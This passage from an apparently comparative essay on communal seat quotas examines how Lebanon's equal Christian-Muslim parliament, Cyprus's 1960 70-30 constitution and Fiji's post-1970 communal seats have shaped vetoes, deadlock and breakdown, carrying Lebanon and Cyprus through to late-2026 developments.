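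An equal split is also easier for Muslims to accept than a Christian majority. Muslims have been under-represented in the chamber since 1992, but Christians have not been able to pass a law without Muslim votes.

Muslim leaders would have trouble agreeing on what should replace the equal split between Christians and Muslims. Sunnis and Shia are close in number and have the same number of seats. A census would show that one group is larger, and the two would then be in dispute with each other as well as with the Christians. When reports circulated in the late 2000s of a plan to divide power in thirds between Christians, Sunnis and Shia, Hezbollah denied wanting it. Thirds would have brought Sunnis no clear gain and formally raised the status of their main rivals.

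The law is a further obstacle, because amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the deputies, or 86 votes. Even a united Muslim half would need 22 Christian votes to change the ratio to, say, 60 to 40. Abolishing the quota may be easier. Article 24 allows an ordinary electoral law to do that, and with every deputy present such a law needs 65 votes, one more than either half has. No speaker or cabinet has tried to force such a law through. The constitution's preamble denies legitimacy to any authority that contradicts the "pact of communal coexistence", and politicians use that phrase to reject almost any decision a major community opposes.

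Syria had final authority over Lebanese politics until 2005. Its troops stayed long after they were due to pull back to the Bekaa under the Taif Agreement, and its intelligence officers settled disputes over cabinets, candidates and electoral districts. Syria had little reason to want the quota abolished, since Lebanese leaders who could not agree needed an arbiter. It withdrew in April 2005, after a bomb killed Rafic Hariri and enormous crowds demanded that its troops leave. The equal halves have now lasted longer without Syrian control than under it, so Syrian power cannot fully explain their survival, though it helps explain why the system worked more smoothly in its first fifteen years.

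Much of the power that a larger Muslim share of seats might have brought was available outside parliament. Hezbollah holds only about a tenth of the seats, but for most of the post-war period its militia was stronger than the army, and it could decide on war with Israel without a vote in parliament. Hezbollah and Berri's Amal movement also won all 27 Shia seats in 2022. Because every cabinet is expected to include the Shia, the two parties can leave a government and claim that it has lost its right to rule. A fixed share of 21 percent can therefore give them a veto, as long as no other party can win any of those seats. Shia leaders have had less need to demand seats in proportion to their population than a ratio of 0.67 would suggest.

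### What the arrangement has cost

The same vetoes have repeatedly stopped the state from working. In November 2006 the Shia ministers resigned from the cabinet of Fouad Siniora, a Sunni. The opposition, which by then included Michel Aoun's large Christian party, declared the cabinet illegitimate and demanded a blocking third. When the president's term ended a year later, parliament could not agree on a successor. In May 2008 the cabinet moved against Hezbollah's private telephone network and removed the head of airport security, who was close to Hezbollah. Hezbollah and its allies responded by seizing much of west Beirut within days. Fighting in Beirut, the mountains and the north killed more than sixty people.

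Qatar brought the leaders to Doha, where they signed an agreement on 21 May. Parliament would elect the army commander, Michel Suleiman, as president. In a cabinet of thirty, the parliamentary majority would have sixteen ministers, the opposition eleven and the president three. Eleven was one more than a third of the cabinet, which gave the opposition a veto. It had failed to win this through eighteen months of protest and obtained it by force. The parties also agreed on smaller electoral districts, which Christian leaders wanted, and promised not to use weapons for political gain. The agreement kept parliament's 64 seats for Christians and 64 for Muslims. In January 2011 ten opposition ministers and one of the president's nominees resigned together and brought down Saad Hariri's government.

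Deputies can also block a presidential election by staying away. By established practice two-thirds of them must attend, so 43 absent deputies can prevent a vote. Lebanon had no president for six months in 2007 and 2008, for 29 months from May 2014 and for 26 months from October 2022. These vacancies directly hurt the Maronites, for whom the presidency is reserved, though Christian parties helped to cause them. Michel Aoun's deputies stayed away for most of the second vacancy, which ended when parliament elected him. The parliament elected in 2009 also extended its own term three times and sat until 2018, partly because the parties could not agree on an electoral law.

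In October 2019 a proposed tax on internet calls set off the largest protests since 2005. Crowds in Christian, Sunni, Shia and Druze towns demanded that the entire political class go, under the slogan "all of them means all of them", and many called for an end to the sectarian system. Prime Minister Saad Hariri resigned within two weeks. The banking system was already failing, and the currency later lost more than nine-tenths of its value. The collapse followed years of government deficits and of central bank borrowing at unsustainable rates, and cannot be blamed on the quota alone. But power-sharing made it harder to hold anyone responsible, because all the main parties had been in government and each could accuse its critics of attacking its community. About a dozen candidates linked to the protests entered parliament in 2022, each in a seat that the law assigned to a sect.

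Lebanon no longer counts its communities, but concern about the balance between them still affects who can become a citizen. A Lebanese woman married to a foreigner cannot pass her nationality to her children, and opponents of reform often argue that letting her do so would add too many Muslim citizens, especially Palestinians and Syrians. The constitution's preamble also rules out the permanent settlement of non-Lebanese.

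### The postponed election of 2026

Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in the 2024 war. In January 2025 parliament ended the third presidential vacancy by electing Joseph Aoun, another army commander, and Nawaf Salam, a former judge, became prime minister. That August the cabinet told the army to plan how to bring all weapons under state control, and Shia ministers walked out in protest. On 2 March 2026 the government banned Hezbollah's military and security activities.

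An election was due in May 2026. On 9 March, during a new Israeli offensive, deputies voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to extend their mandate by two years. Since neither half has more than 64 deputies, at least twelve Christians and twelve Muslims must have voted for it. According to L'Orient Today's *Parliament extends its mandate by two years* (2026), deputies argued that an election was impossible when the fighting had killed more than 400 people and displaced almost half a million. Opponents appealed, but the Constitutional Council unanimously upheld the extension on 7 April. According to International IDEA's *Parliamentary elections postponed by two years until 2028* (2026), the council found that exceptional security conditions justified the delay but said that the extension should be shortened if circumstances allowed.

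The war was not the only obstacle. The deputy speaker, Elias Bou Saab, said in Al-Anbaa's *اجتماع للجنة النيابية الفرعية المكلفة درس اقتراحات القوانين الانتخابية ومناقشتها* (2026) that a subcommittee on electoral law had stopped work on 2 October 2025, after George Adwan of the Lebanese Forces, a large Christian party, suspended his participation. One of the main disputes in 2025 was about emigrants, whose place in the census had been argued over ninety years earlier. The 2017 law provides for six deputies for Lebanese abroad, three Christian and three Muslim, but in 2018 and 2022 emigrants voted for the ordinary seats in their home districts. The Lebanese Forces wanted to keep that arrangement, while Amal and Hezbollah preferred the six seats, which would confine the emigrants' influence to a small part of the chamber.

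Bou Saab reconvened the subcommittee on 5 October 2026. It had ten bills before it, according to Ibrahim's *«القوات» لا تعرف ماذا تريد*, a piece hostile to the Lebanese Forces. Some would amend the present law. Others would make the quota stricter by having each sect elect its own deputies, the idea from 2013, and others would remove it by carrying out Taif, which meant abolishing political sectarianism and creating a Senate.

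Adwan refused to discuss any new law until the state had dealt with Hezbollah's weapons, which he called "linked to the future system" in Naharnet's *Bou Saab after electoral law session* (2026). He wanted an early election under the existing law. Lebanon24's *عدوان تقدّم باقتراح قانون لتقصير ولاية مجلس النواب* (2026) reported that two weeks later he filed a bill to shorten parliament's term. Others discussed delaying the election until 2030, but Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030* (2026) found no decision or political agreement to do so.

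The Shia mufti Ahmad Kabalan made the most open demand for a chamber without quotas. In a sermon on 27 November, which MTV Lebanon's *قبلان* reported, he said it was time to apply every clause of Taif, above all those on electing parliament outside sectarian quotas. He also called Lebanon's formula "consensual only" and said that anyone who struck at the consensual pact struck at the heart of the country. He seems to want a parliament that follows numbers, within a system where the communities still have to agree.

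Christians have an obvious reason to hesitate. They now have 64 of the 128 seats, but on Statistics Lebanon's estimate they would have about 41 under proportional representation if everyone voted for their own community. In return they would get a Senate, but no text defines its composition or detailed powers. Under Article 22 it would be created only with the first non-sectarian chamber, so Christians would have to give up their half before seeing how the Senate worked. Muslims who want Taif carried out can reply that Christians accepted this sequence in 1989 and have benefited from the temporary arrangement ever since.

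Hezbollah's arms make the bargain harder. A party that can no longer rely on a militia has more reason to care about votes, and its opponents have more reason to ask it to disarm before they discuss seats. The timing of Kabalan's sermon fits that explanation but does not prove it, since Berri was making similar demands when Hezbollah was near the height of its power. Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026) describes the quarrel as one about the order of reforms. Three figures who all appeal to Taif have different priorities. Kabalan stresses the non-sectarian chamber, Ali al-Khatib, another senior Shia cleric, insists on Israeli withdrawal, and Michel Moawad, a Maronite deputy whose father was the first president elected under Taif, wants decisions already taken to be enforced.

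At the start of December the government approved an amendment to the electoral law and left parliament to decide on a women's quota, according to Khalifa (2026), in *موافقة حكومية على تعديل قانون الانتخابات*. Within days Hezbollah's supporters protested in Beirut because the government had referred an explosives case involving the group to the Judicial Council, a special court. An image showed a poster of the Taif Agreement being trampled. Prime Minister Salam called that "high treason" and refused to reverse the March ban, Asharq Al-Awsat reported on 6 December in *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026).

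## Cyprus: the 70 to 30 constitution of 1960

Cyprus put its communal shares in constitutional articles that nobody could lawfully amend, and Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed those articles by treaty. Power-sharing still collapsed after forty months, whereas Lebanon's six-to-five ratio lasted 46 years even though a simple majority in parliament could have changed it. Population change cannot explain the collapse in Cyprus, because the ratio between the two communities' populations was about the same in 1963 as in 1960.

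Greek Cypriots, who are mostly Orthodox Christians, began an armed revolt against British rule in 1955. They wanted enosis, union with Greece, rather than independence. The leaders of the mostly Muslim Turkish Cypriots responded by demanding taksim, the partition of the island between Greece and Turkey. In February 1959 the Greek and Turkish prime ministers agreed in Zurich on an independent state that would join neither country, and eight days later Britain and the leaders of both communities accepted the terms in London. Cypriots never voted on the settlement, and Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot leader who became president, said afterwards that he had signed only because he feared the consequences of refusing.

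### The shares and the vetoes

The 1960 census counted 442,521 Greek Cypriots, 104,350 Turkish Cypriots and about 31,000 others, according to *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (Plaza, 1965). By these figures, Turkish Cypriots were 18 percent of residents.

The constitution recognised only two communities, Greek and Turkish, which it defined by origin, language, culture or religion. Citizens who fitted neither definition had three months to choose one. Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics all joined the Greek community. Makarios later put the ratio of Greeks to Turks at 81.14 to 18.86. This matches the census if Armenians and Maronites are counted as Greeks and the British and the small remainder are left out. The table uses his figures.

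| Institution | Turkish Cypriot share | Turkish Cypriot ratio | Greek Cypriot ratio | Weight of one Turkish Cypriot relative to one Greek Cypriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives (15 of 50), cabinet (3 of 10), civil service, police | 30% | 1.59 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| Army (800 of 2,000) | 40% | 2.12 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| Cypriot judges on the Supreme Constitutional Court (1 of 2) | 50% | 2.65 | 0.62 | 4.3 |

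Each community elected its own deputies from a communal roll. A proportional division would have given Turkish Cypriots nine or ten seats instead of fifteen. Article 62 made the 70 to 30 split "independent of any statistical data" (ICL, *Cyprus Constitution*, 1960), so no future census could affect it.

The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each community chose its own. The vice-president appointed the three Turkish Cypriot ministers, one of whom had to run foreign affairs, defence or finance. Either leader could permanently veto laws and cabinet decisions on specified matters of foreign affairs, defence and security.

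Tax laws, municipal laws and changes to the electoral law needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot deputies who voted. Eight Turkish Cypriots could therefore defeat a tax bill that the other 42 deputies supported. If only three Turkish Cypriots voted, two of them could defeat it.

### Articles that nobody could amend

Article 182 barred any amendment of the constitution's "basic articles", which came from the Zurich Agreement and were listed in an annex. They included the 70 to 30 ratio, the vetoes and the separate majorities. Even a unanimous vote of the fifty deputies could not lawfully have changed the ratio to 75 to 25. Other articles could be amended with the support of two-thirds of each community's deputies.

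A minority has reason to want a ban on amendment, since a promise that the majority can revise gives it little protection. Greek Cypriot leaders replied that the makers of one constitution had no right to bind the makers of the next, and that the ban had political significance but no legal value. The ban also prevented bargaining. For example, Turkish Cypriots could not have traded a few civil service posts for firmer control of their own schools, because neither side could lawfully carry out its part of the deal. Anyone who wanted reform therefore had to either abandon the attempt or violate the constitution.

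Two treaties added international protection. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus promised Greece, Turkey and Britain that it would respect its own constitution and would not unite with any other state. In return, the three powers guaranteed the island's independence and the basic articles of its constitution. If someone breached the treaty and the guarantors could not agree on a joint response, each could act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" the treaty had created (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus*). The Cyprus Mail's *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording* criticizes the treaty for leaving open whether a guarantor could use force. Under the Treaty of Alliance, Greece stationed 950 soldiers on the island and Turkey 650. Britain kept two military bases.

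A quarrel about jobs in the Cypriot civil service could therefore become a dispute between three members of NATO.

### Three years of quarrels

The civil service quota caused trouble from the start. In May 1960 the British colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, told parliament that officials had filled most senior posts "with strict regard to the 70–30 ratio". He also promised that nobody would lose a post and that only fully competent people would get one (Hansard, 1960). These promises were hard to reconcile with the quota in the rest of the service. If the same fraction of each community was qualified, the quota required recruiting qualified Turkish Cypriots at about 1.8 times the rate of qualified Greek Cypriots.

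Makarios (1963) wrote in *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State* that by late 1963 some posts were vacant because the Public Service Commission could find no qualified Turkish Cypriots, even after lowering the requirements. It temporarily appointed Greek Cypriots to others. Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was not enforcing the ratio. Makarios wanted the quota reduced and so had good reason to stress its drawbacks, but it may be true both that the posts were hard to fill and that Greek Cypriot officials had little wish to fill them with Turkish Cypriots.

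The army was never built. The cabinet voted for units that mixed the two communities throughout, while Vice-President Fazıl Küçük wanted separate companies. He vetoed the plan on 20 October 1961, the only time he used that power, according to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. Makarios then said the country could not afford an army anyway. Both communities formed paramilitary forces instead.

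Turkish Cypriot deputies used their separate majority to block tax bills, which left the state without tax legislation for several months. They later defeated an income tax bill too. In response, the House taxed non-citizens, while each community's elected chamber taxed its own members. The country ended up with three income tax systems, and Makarios claimed that evasion reached record levels. He also said that the deputies had no objection to the bills themselves and were blocking them for unrelated reasons. They were probably using taxes to press for the posts and municipalities that the constitution had promised Turkish Cypriots.

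The dispute over municipalities was the hardest to settle. The constitution required separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five largest towns and left the president and vice-president to agree on the boundaries. But Greek and Turkish Cypriots often lived in the same streets. Küçük proposed assigning each street to the community that owned more of its frontage. Makarios objected that many owners had tenants from the other community, and that the resulting areas would not be contiguous. Greek Cypriots also feared that dividing the towns would be a step towards dividing the island. Turkish Cypriots took the refusal to divide the towns as proof that Greek Cypriots would not honour the constitution.

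The Supreme Constitutional Court, with one judge from each community and a foreign president, was supposed to settle such disputes. In April 1963 it struck down both sides' unilateral attempts to deal with the municipalities. Its president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, resigned soon afterwards. Plaza observed that the court could resolve questions of interpretation but not political differences.

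### The thirteen points

On 30 November 1963, Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have ended the vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the municipalities, the police and the courts, and let the Public Service Commission make all its decisions by simple majority. Turkish Cypriot quotas in the civil service, police and army would have fallen gradually to the population ratio through normal appointments. In exchange, the vice-president could have stood in for an absent president, which the constitution did not allow.

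Makarios did not ask for a smaller Turkish Cypriot share of the House or the cabinet. Without separate majorities, the fifteen Turkish Cypriot deputies out of fifty could not block an ordinary law, so he could leave the number of seats unchanged.

Küçük did not reply at once, and by one report he had agreed to consider the proposals. Turkey rejected them all. Turkish Cypriot leaders then refused to discuss any amendment, arguing that the republic rested on two communities rather than a majority and a minority. They also noticed that many of the amendments were to articles meant to be permanent. In 1966 the Greek Cypriot newspaper Patris published a secret document, now known as the Akritas plan, which gave them further reason for suspicion. It described amending the constitution as a step towards ending the treaties and achieving self-determination, and provided for quickly suppressing any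 violent resistance.

Fighting began in Nicosia, the capital, on 21 December 1963, after Greek Cypriot police shot two Turkish Cypriots dead in a confrontation over identity checks. Three days later the Turkish contingent left its camp and took up positions on the northern edge of the city, according to *The Constitution*, a history by the UN force in Cyprus (UNFICYP). British troops patrolled a ceasefire line, the "green line", from the end of the month, and UN peacekeepers arrived in March 1964.

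### Withdrawal or expulsion

The Turkish Cypriot ministers, deputies and most civil servants stopped working in the government during these weeks. The Government of Cyprus's *The Cyprus Question* gives the official Greek Cypriot view that they withdrew, and that their leaders were following Turkey's plan for partition and pressed ordinary Turkish Cypriots to move into enclaves. It quotes Küçük telling foreign reporters on 30 December that the constitution was dead and "Call it partition if you like".

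Turkish Cypriots describe the same events as a seizure of the state. A book for the Friends of North Cyprus Parliamentary Group (1988), a British group sympathetic to them, calls this period the "overthrow of the Cyprus Republic". Even the vocabulary is disputed, and *The Excuse of State Necessity And Its Implications on the Cyprus Conflict* (Özersay, 2004) puts both "withdrawal" and "ejection" in quotation marks.

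Plaza's account supports part of each version. He wrote that the green line kept the vice-president, ministers and deputies from their offices, "even if political motives alone might not have done so". Force or fear had driven many thousands of Turkish Cypriots from their homes. Yet at the London conference of January 1964 their leaders asked for the physical separation of the two communities, which was hardly compatible with returning to the old government.

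Turkish Cypriots may have left partly by choice, but the evidence that Greek Cypriots kept them out is stronger for 1965. Early that year, Turkish Cypriot leaders told Plaza that they would negotiate only within the 1960 constitution and its mixed cabinet. When their deputies asked to return to the House in July, its president, Glafcos Clerides, required them to accept the changes made in their absence, including the end of the separate majorities that the constitution had promised them.

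### What did the damage

Cyprus had an oversized quota, strong vetoes, two communities that wanted different countries, and three foreign guarantors. All four were present from the start, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated using this case alone, but the quarrels still provide some useful evidence.

Country Studies names the civil service ratio as the leading cause of disagreement. A job quota creates a new grievance every time someone misses a promotion. But the extra seats in the House had no part in the deadlocks. Turkish Cypriots could have blocked a tax bill just as easily with nine deputies as with fifteen, because the law required a majority of the Turkish Cypriot deputies. Lebanon's Christians have a representation ratio of about 1.56 today, almost the same as the Turkish Cypriots' 1.59, and their share of seats has lasted for more than three decades.

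The separate majorities did more harm than the vice-president's veto. Plaza concluded that the deadlocks over taxes and municipalities "contributed largely" to the crisis. The vice-president used his veto only once, on an army that Makarios himself doubted the country could afford. Still, a veto can only block a measure that people already disagree about, and the tax bills failed because of a disagreement about something other than tax.

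The rival aims of enosis (union with Greece) and partition explain why the two sides could not compromise. Towns elsewhere have run separate or joint services without civil war, but in Cyprus, Greek Cypriots saw separate municipalities as the beginning of partition, and Turkish Cypriots saw joint ones as the removal of a barrier to enosis. Plaza was "certain" that enosis was the most decisive aspect of the problem. He was writing after a year of fighting, when positions had hardened, and he found Greek Cypriots less united behind enosis than their slogans suggested. Turkey also objected, in a letter circulated by the United Nations, that he had exceeded his mandate by giving opinions. But the quarrels before 1963 fit his judgement. Papastylianos's *The Cypriot Doctrine of Necessity within the Context of Emergency Discourse* likewise traces the crisis to the strategic use of the constitution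 by leaders on both sides.

Greece and Turkey shaped the bargaining, but they had less to do with the breakdown of 1963 than with what followed it. Greek Cypriots resented a constitution that two foreign governments had designed. Turkish Cypriot leaders knew they could count on Turkey's support if they refused amendments, and Turkey's quick rejection of the thirteen points left Küçük little room to negotiate even if he had wanted to.

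This evidence suggests that the two communities' rival aims were the main cause of the breakdown, and that the requirement for separate majorities allowed those aims to paralyse the state. A smaller Turkish Cypriot quota would have removed one real grievance but probably would not have saved the republic.

### Government by necessity

During 1964 the House, now entirely Greek Cypriot, created a national guard, introduced conscription, merged the municipalities and reorganised the courts. The constitution entitled Turkish Cypriots to take part in all these decisions. The UN Security Council still treated the Greek Cypriot authorities as the government of Cyprus, in its resolution of 4 March 1964 and afterwards.

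The legal challenge arose after a court granted bail to Mustafa Ibrahim and other Turkish Cypriots accused of armed insurrection, and the attorney-general appealed (Cyprus Mail, *The law of necessity in Cyprus*, 2022). The appeal went to a new Supreme Court, which the House had formed that year by merging the two highest courts. The defence argued that the law creating the new court was invalid because no Turkish Cypriot deputy had voted on it, the vice-president had not signed it, and the official gazette had published it only in Greek.

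Three Greek Cypriot judges upheld the law in November 1964 under the doctrine of necessity, reasoning that a state may depart from its constitution when it could not otherwise survive. One of them set out four conditions: the necessity must be imperative, there must be no other remedy, the measure must be proportionate, and it must last only as long as the emergency. *The Doctrine of Necessity in Ibrahim, the Material Constitution of Cyprus* points out that the doctrine let the republic function without Turkish Cypriots, even though the constitution was based on their participation.

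Without a ruling of this kind, Cyprus would have had no valid way to pass a tax law or hear an appeal. But the condition that measures be temporary has had little effect. The doctrine is still in use, and legal scholars interviewed for Politis' *Doctrine of Necessity Still Underpins Cyprus State, 62 Years On* were concerned about how long it has lasted.

The House could not repeal the Turkish Cypriots' 30 percent share, so the state left it in the constitution and governed without applying it. The ban on amendment therefore protected the wording of the guarantee far better than its application. If the articles had been open to amendment, Greek Cypriots would still have needed Turkish Cypriot votes to change them lawfully. After the Ibrahim judgment, they could do much of what they wanted without those votes.

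### 1974 and the empty seats

On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens used the Greek Cypriot national guard to overthrow Makarios and install a supporter of enosis. Turkey invaded five days later, citing its rights under the Treaty of Guarantee, after Britain had declined to act with it. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkish forces advanced again and took more than a third of the island. Most Greek Cypriots in the north fled or had to leave for the south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south moved north. In 1983 the north declared independence, which only Turkey recognises.

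Turkey had a strong case that the coup breached the treaty, since the plotters wanted union with Greece, which the treaty prohibited. But the treaty allowed a guarantor to act only to restore the order of 1960, and the invasion divided the island, which the treaty also ruled out. Turkish Cypriots reply that nothing remained to restore, because Greek Cypriots had dismantled that order ten years earlier.

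The 70 to 30 ratio remains in law. In 1985 the House expanded from 50 seats to 80, with 56 for Greek Cypriots and 24 for Turkish Cypriots, according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*. The constitution required two-thirds of the Turkish Cypriot deputies to approve any change in the number of seats, but there were no Turkish Cypriot deputies at the time. The 24 seats have always been empty.

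The guarantee was meant to protect Turkish Cypriots, but it prevented some of them from voting. Ibrahim Aziz, a Turkish Cypriot living in the government-controlled part of Nicosia, asked in 2001 to register for the parliamentary election. Officials refused because the constitution allowed Turkish Cypriots to register only on the Turkish roll, which was not in operation. In *Aziz v Cyprus* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that his exclusion violated his right to vote and discriminated against him.

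A 2006 law lets Turkish Cypriots who live in the government-controlled area vote and stand in elections for the 56 filled seats. Those in the north still cannot vote for the House, but many can vote in European elections, which use no communal quota. In 2019 a Turkish Cypriot academic, Niyazi Kızılyürek, won a seat in the European Parliament on the list of a mainly Greek Cypriot party.

### The Annan Plan

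Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, proposed a federation of two states in 2004. His plan mixed fixed and indexed shares. The Senate would have had 24 members from each state, whatever their populations. Seats in the lower house would have followed the number of citizens in each state, but each state would have had at least a quarter of the seats. A six-member council, with at least two members from each state, would have replaced the president. Its decisions would have needed support from at least one member from each side. Turkish Cypriots would have held its rotating chair for a third of the time.

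The Turkish Cypriot share of seats could have grown with the population but could not have fallen below 25 percent. A single supporting vote on the council would also have been easier to obtain than the separate majorities of 1960, which required more than half of one community's deputies.

In separate referendums on 24 April 2004, about 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots voted for the plan and 76 percent of Greek Cypriots voted against it. Many Greek Cypriots objected to terms that had little to do with quotas, such as the continued presence of Turkish troops, the limits on recovering property and the guarantor powers' continuing role. They also had less to lose by refusing, since Cyprus was due to join the European Union a week later with or without a settlement.

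### The talks in late 2026

The two sides still negotiate over a federation with "political equality", which in UN usage means that both communities take an effective part in federal decisions, not that they have equal numbers. At the last full round of talks, at Crans-Montana in Switzerland in 2017, the two sides discussed a presidency that Greek Cypriots would hold for two-thirds of the time and Turkish Cypriots for one-third. They also discussed requiring at least one favourable Turkish Cypriot vote for federal decisions. The talks failed, with security and the guarantees among the main obstacles.

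Tufan Erhürman, who supports a federation, became the Turkish Cypriot leader in October 2025 after defeating an incumbent who wanted two separate states. He has set four conditions for new negotiations: prior acceptance of political equality, including the rotating presidency; a time limit; no reopening of points already agreed; and an assurance that Turkish Cypriots will not return to their present isolation if the Greek Cypriot side walks away. In August 2026 he said that political equality was not negotiable, according to Politis' *Έρχιουρμαν* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides accuses Erhurman of ‘setting preconditions’ on resumption of talks* (2026) reported that President Nikos Christodoulides accused him that October of setting preconditions by insisting on the rotating presidency.

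The events of 1963 help explain both positions. Turkish Cypriots saw their constitutional share of power lose its effect once Greek Cypriots controlled the state, so they want the most visible part of their share settled before they discuss anything else. Greek Cypriots remember the tax deadlocks and are wary of promising a veto before they know which decisions it will cover. A one-third share of the presidency would also be larger than the 30 percent of 1960. Nobody knows the ratio between the two communities today, because no census has covered both since 1960 and many people have moved to the north from Turkey.

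The leaders have continued to reach small agreements. On 9 November 2026 they agreed to open two more crossing points between north and south, according to Cyprus Mail's *‘An important step’ towards ‘the ultimate goal’, Christodoulides says of tripartite* (2026). Later that month Erhürman said that both would meet the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in December, after elections in the north. On 6 December Kanli reported in *Η τελευταία προσπάθεια Γκουτέρες για το Κυπριακό* (2026) that the two sides disagreed about what the meeting should discuss. They had not agreed that it would lead to formal negotiations or to a wider conference with the guarantor powers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

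## Fiji: communal seats and four coups, 1970 to 2013

In Fiji, an island state in the South Pacific, soldiers from the protected group overthrew the constitution that protected it, whereas the Turkish Cypriots lost their guaranteed share because the larger community stopped honouring it. Fiji's army, which was almost entirely indigenous Fijian, seized power twice in 1987 in the name of indigenous rights. Indigenous gunmen made the same argument when they took the government hostage in 2000. In 2006 the army staged the country's fourth coup, this time against a government led by the main indigenous party. The army commander's government abolished communal seats in 2013.

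### An Indo-Fijian plurality and its end

Fiji's principal chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in 1874. The next year measles killed at least a fifth of the indigenous population, which kept shrinking until the early 1920s. About 60,000 Indian labourers arrived between 1879 and 1916 under indenture, a contract that bound them to work for a fixed term, mostly on sugar plantations. Most stayed, and their descendants were a young population with high birth rates. By the 1946 census, Indo-Fijians narrowly outnumbered indigenous Fijians, whom the state now calls iTaukei.

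| Year | Indigenous Fijians | Indo-Fijians | Others | Indigenous share | Indo-Fijian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 202,176 | 240,960 | 33,591 | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| 1976 | 259,932 | 292,896 | 35,240 | 44.2% | 49.8% |
| 1986 | 329,305 | 348,708 | 37,366 | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| 1996 | 393,575 | 338,818 | 42,684 | 50.8% | 43.7% |
| 2007 | 475,739 | 313,798 | 47,734 | 56.8% | 37.5% |
| 2019–20 (survey) | 535,554 | 295,327 | 33,251 | 62.0% | 34.2% |

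The counts for 1966 to 1986 come from Cottrell and Ghai's *Between Coups*, a history of Fiji's constitution-making. The counts for 1996 and 2007 are the Bureau of Statistics' final figures, as given in fijivillage's *Bureau Releases Final Figures*.

Indo-Fijians' numerical lead over indigenous Fijians was already shrinking before the coups of 1987. Indo-Fijian birth rates fell earlier and faster than indigenous ones, and from 1966 to 1986 the indigenous population grew by 63 percent while the Indo-Fijian population grew by 45 percent. If both had kept growing at those rates, indigenous Fijians would have become the larger group in about 1996. The coups sped up the change by driving Indo-Fijians to emigrate, mainly to Australia, New Zealand and North America. There were about 35,000 fewer Indo-Fijians in 2007 than in 1986, although births still outnumbered deaths.

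The government published no figures by community from the 2017 census, and the attorney-general told parliament that officials had not collected any. The last row of the table therefore relies on a household survey reported in The Fiji Times' *Fiji’s total population stands at 864,132*. A 2023–24 survey of working-age people found similar shares, 61 percent iTaukei and 35 percent Indo-Fijian, according to The Fiji Times' *iTaukei make up majority of Fiji’s workforce*. The Bureau of Statistics now projects a slight population decline, and *Fiji population growth turns negative* (Matairakula, 2026) lists continuing emigration among the causes.

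### The parliament of 1970

Colonial Fiji gave its communities equal numbers of seats whatever their size. In 1937 the Legislative Council had five European, five Fijian and five Indian members, although Europeans were about 2 percent of the population. As independence approached, the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party (NFP) wanted a common roll, one list of voters with no racial seats. Indigenous leaders and most Europeans wanted to keep communal rolls. Four politicians from each of the two main parties negotiated in secret in 1969, and Fiji became independent the next year without putting the result to a referendum or an election.

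The compromise was a House of Representatives with 52 seats of two kinds:

| | Indigenous Fijians | Indo-Fijians | General electors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communal seats | 12 | 12 | 3 | 27 |
| National seats | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 8 | 52 |

General electors were everyone else, including Europeans, Chinese and people of mixed descent. Only members of a community voted for its communal seats. Each national seat was reserved for a deputy from a particular community, but everyone in the constituency voted for it. Each voter therefore had four votes, one for a communal seat and one for each of the three types of national seat.

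The extra seats went to the general electors. Based on the 1966 census, their representation ratio was 2.18, compared with 1.00 for indigenous Fijians and 0.84 for Indo-Fijians. General electors mostly supported the Alliance Party, the mainly indigenous party led by Ratu Kamisese Mara, a high chief from the eastern islands of Lau. Their support gave the party a good chance of governing without a formal indigenous majority.

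Indigenous Fijians had a firmer guarantee in the Senate, where the Great Council of Chiefs nominated eight of the 22 members. Whoever won elections to the House, Parliament could not change certain laws on indigenous affairs and land without the consent of six of those eight.

The parties had agreed on the electoral system only for the first election after independence. In 1975 a royal commission under Harry Street, a British law professor, recommended ending the racial reservation of the national seats. Mara's government ignored the recommendation. The NFP accused it of bad faith, but Cottrell and Ghai report a suggestion that the party was privately content. Its leaders could see that Indo-Fijians might soon be the smaller group, and equal numbers of seats would then favour them.

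In the first election the national seats helped the Alliance, which won about 24 percent of the Indo-Fijian vote as well as most of the indigenous vote. In April 1977 a nationalist party split the indigenous vote, and the NFP won exactly half the seats in the House. The governor-general offered the premiership to the NFP's leader, but the party argued for several days over what to do, and the governor-general reappointed Mara.

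### How the government changed in April 1987

The Fiji Labour Party, founded in 1985, appealed to workers of all communities. Its leader was Timoci Bavadra, an indigenous doctor from the west of the main island. Labour formed a coalition with the NFP to avoid splitting the opposition vote, and in April 1987 the coalition won 28 seats to the Alliance's 24.

The coalition won all 12 Indo-Fijian communal seats and none of the 12 indigenous ones. Only about a tenth of indigenous voters supported it. Its other 16 seats were all national, and the decisive contests were in and around Suva, the capital. A hypothetical national constituency might have 5,400 Indo-Fijian voters, 4,200 indigenous voters and 400 general electors. There, 85 percent of the Indo-Fijian votes and 10 percent of the indigenous votes would give the coalition 5,010 of the 10,000 votes. It would then win all three national seats,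 including the one reserved for an indigenous Fijian.

Seven indigenous deputies in the coalition, including Bavadra, entered parliament this way. The House still had its quota of 22 indigenous Fijians, but most indigenous voters had not chosen the government or the indigenous members in it. Lebanon also lets voters from other communities help choose the deputies for a community's reserved seats, but it reserves the presidency for a Maronite, and Fiji had no such reserved office.

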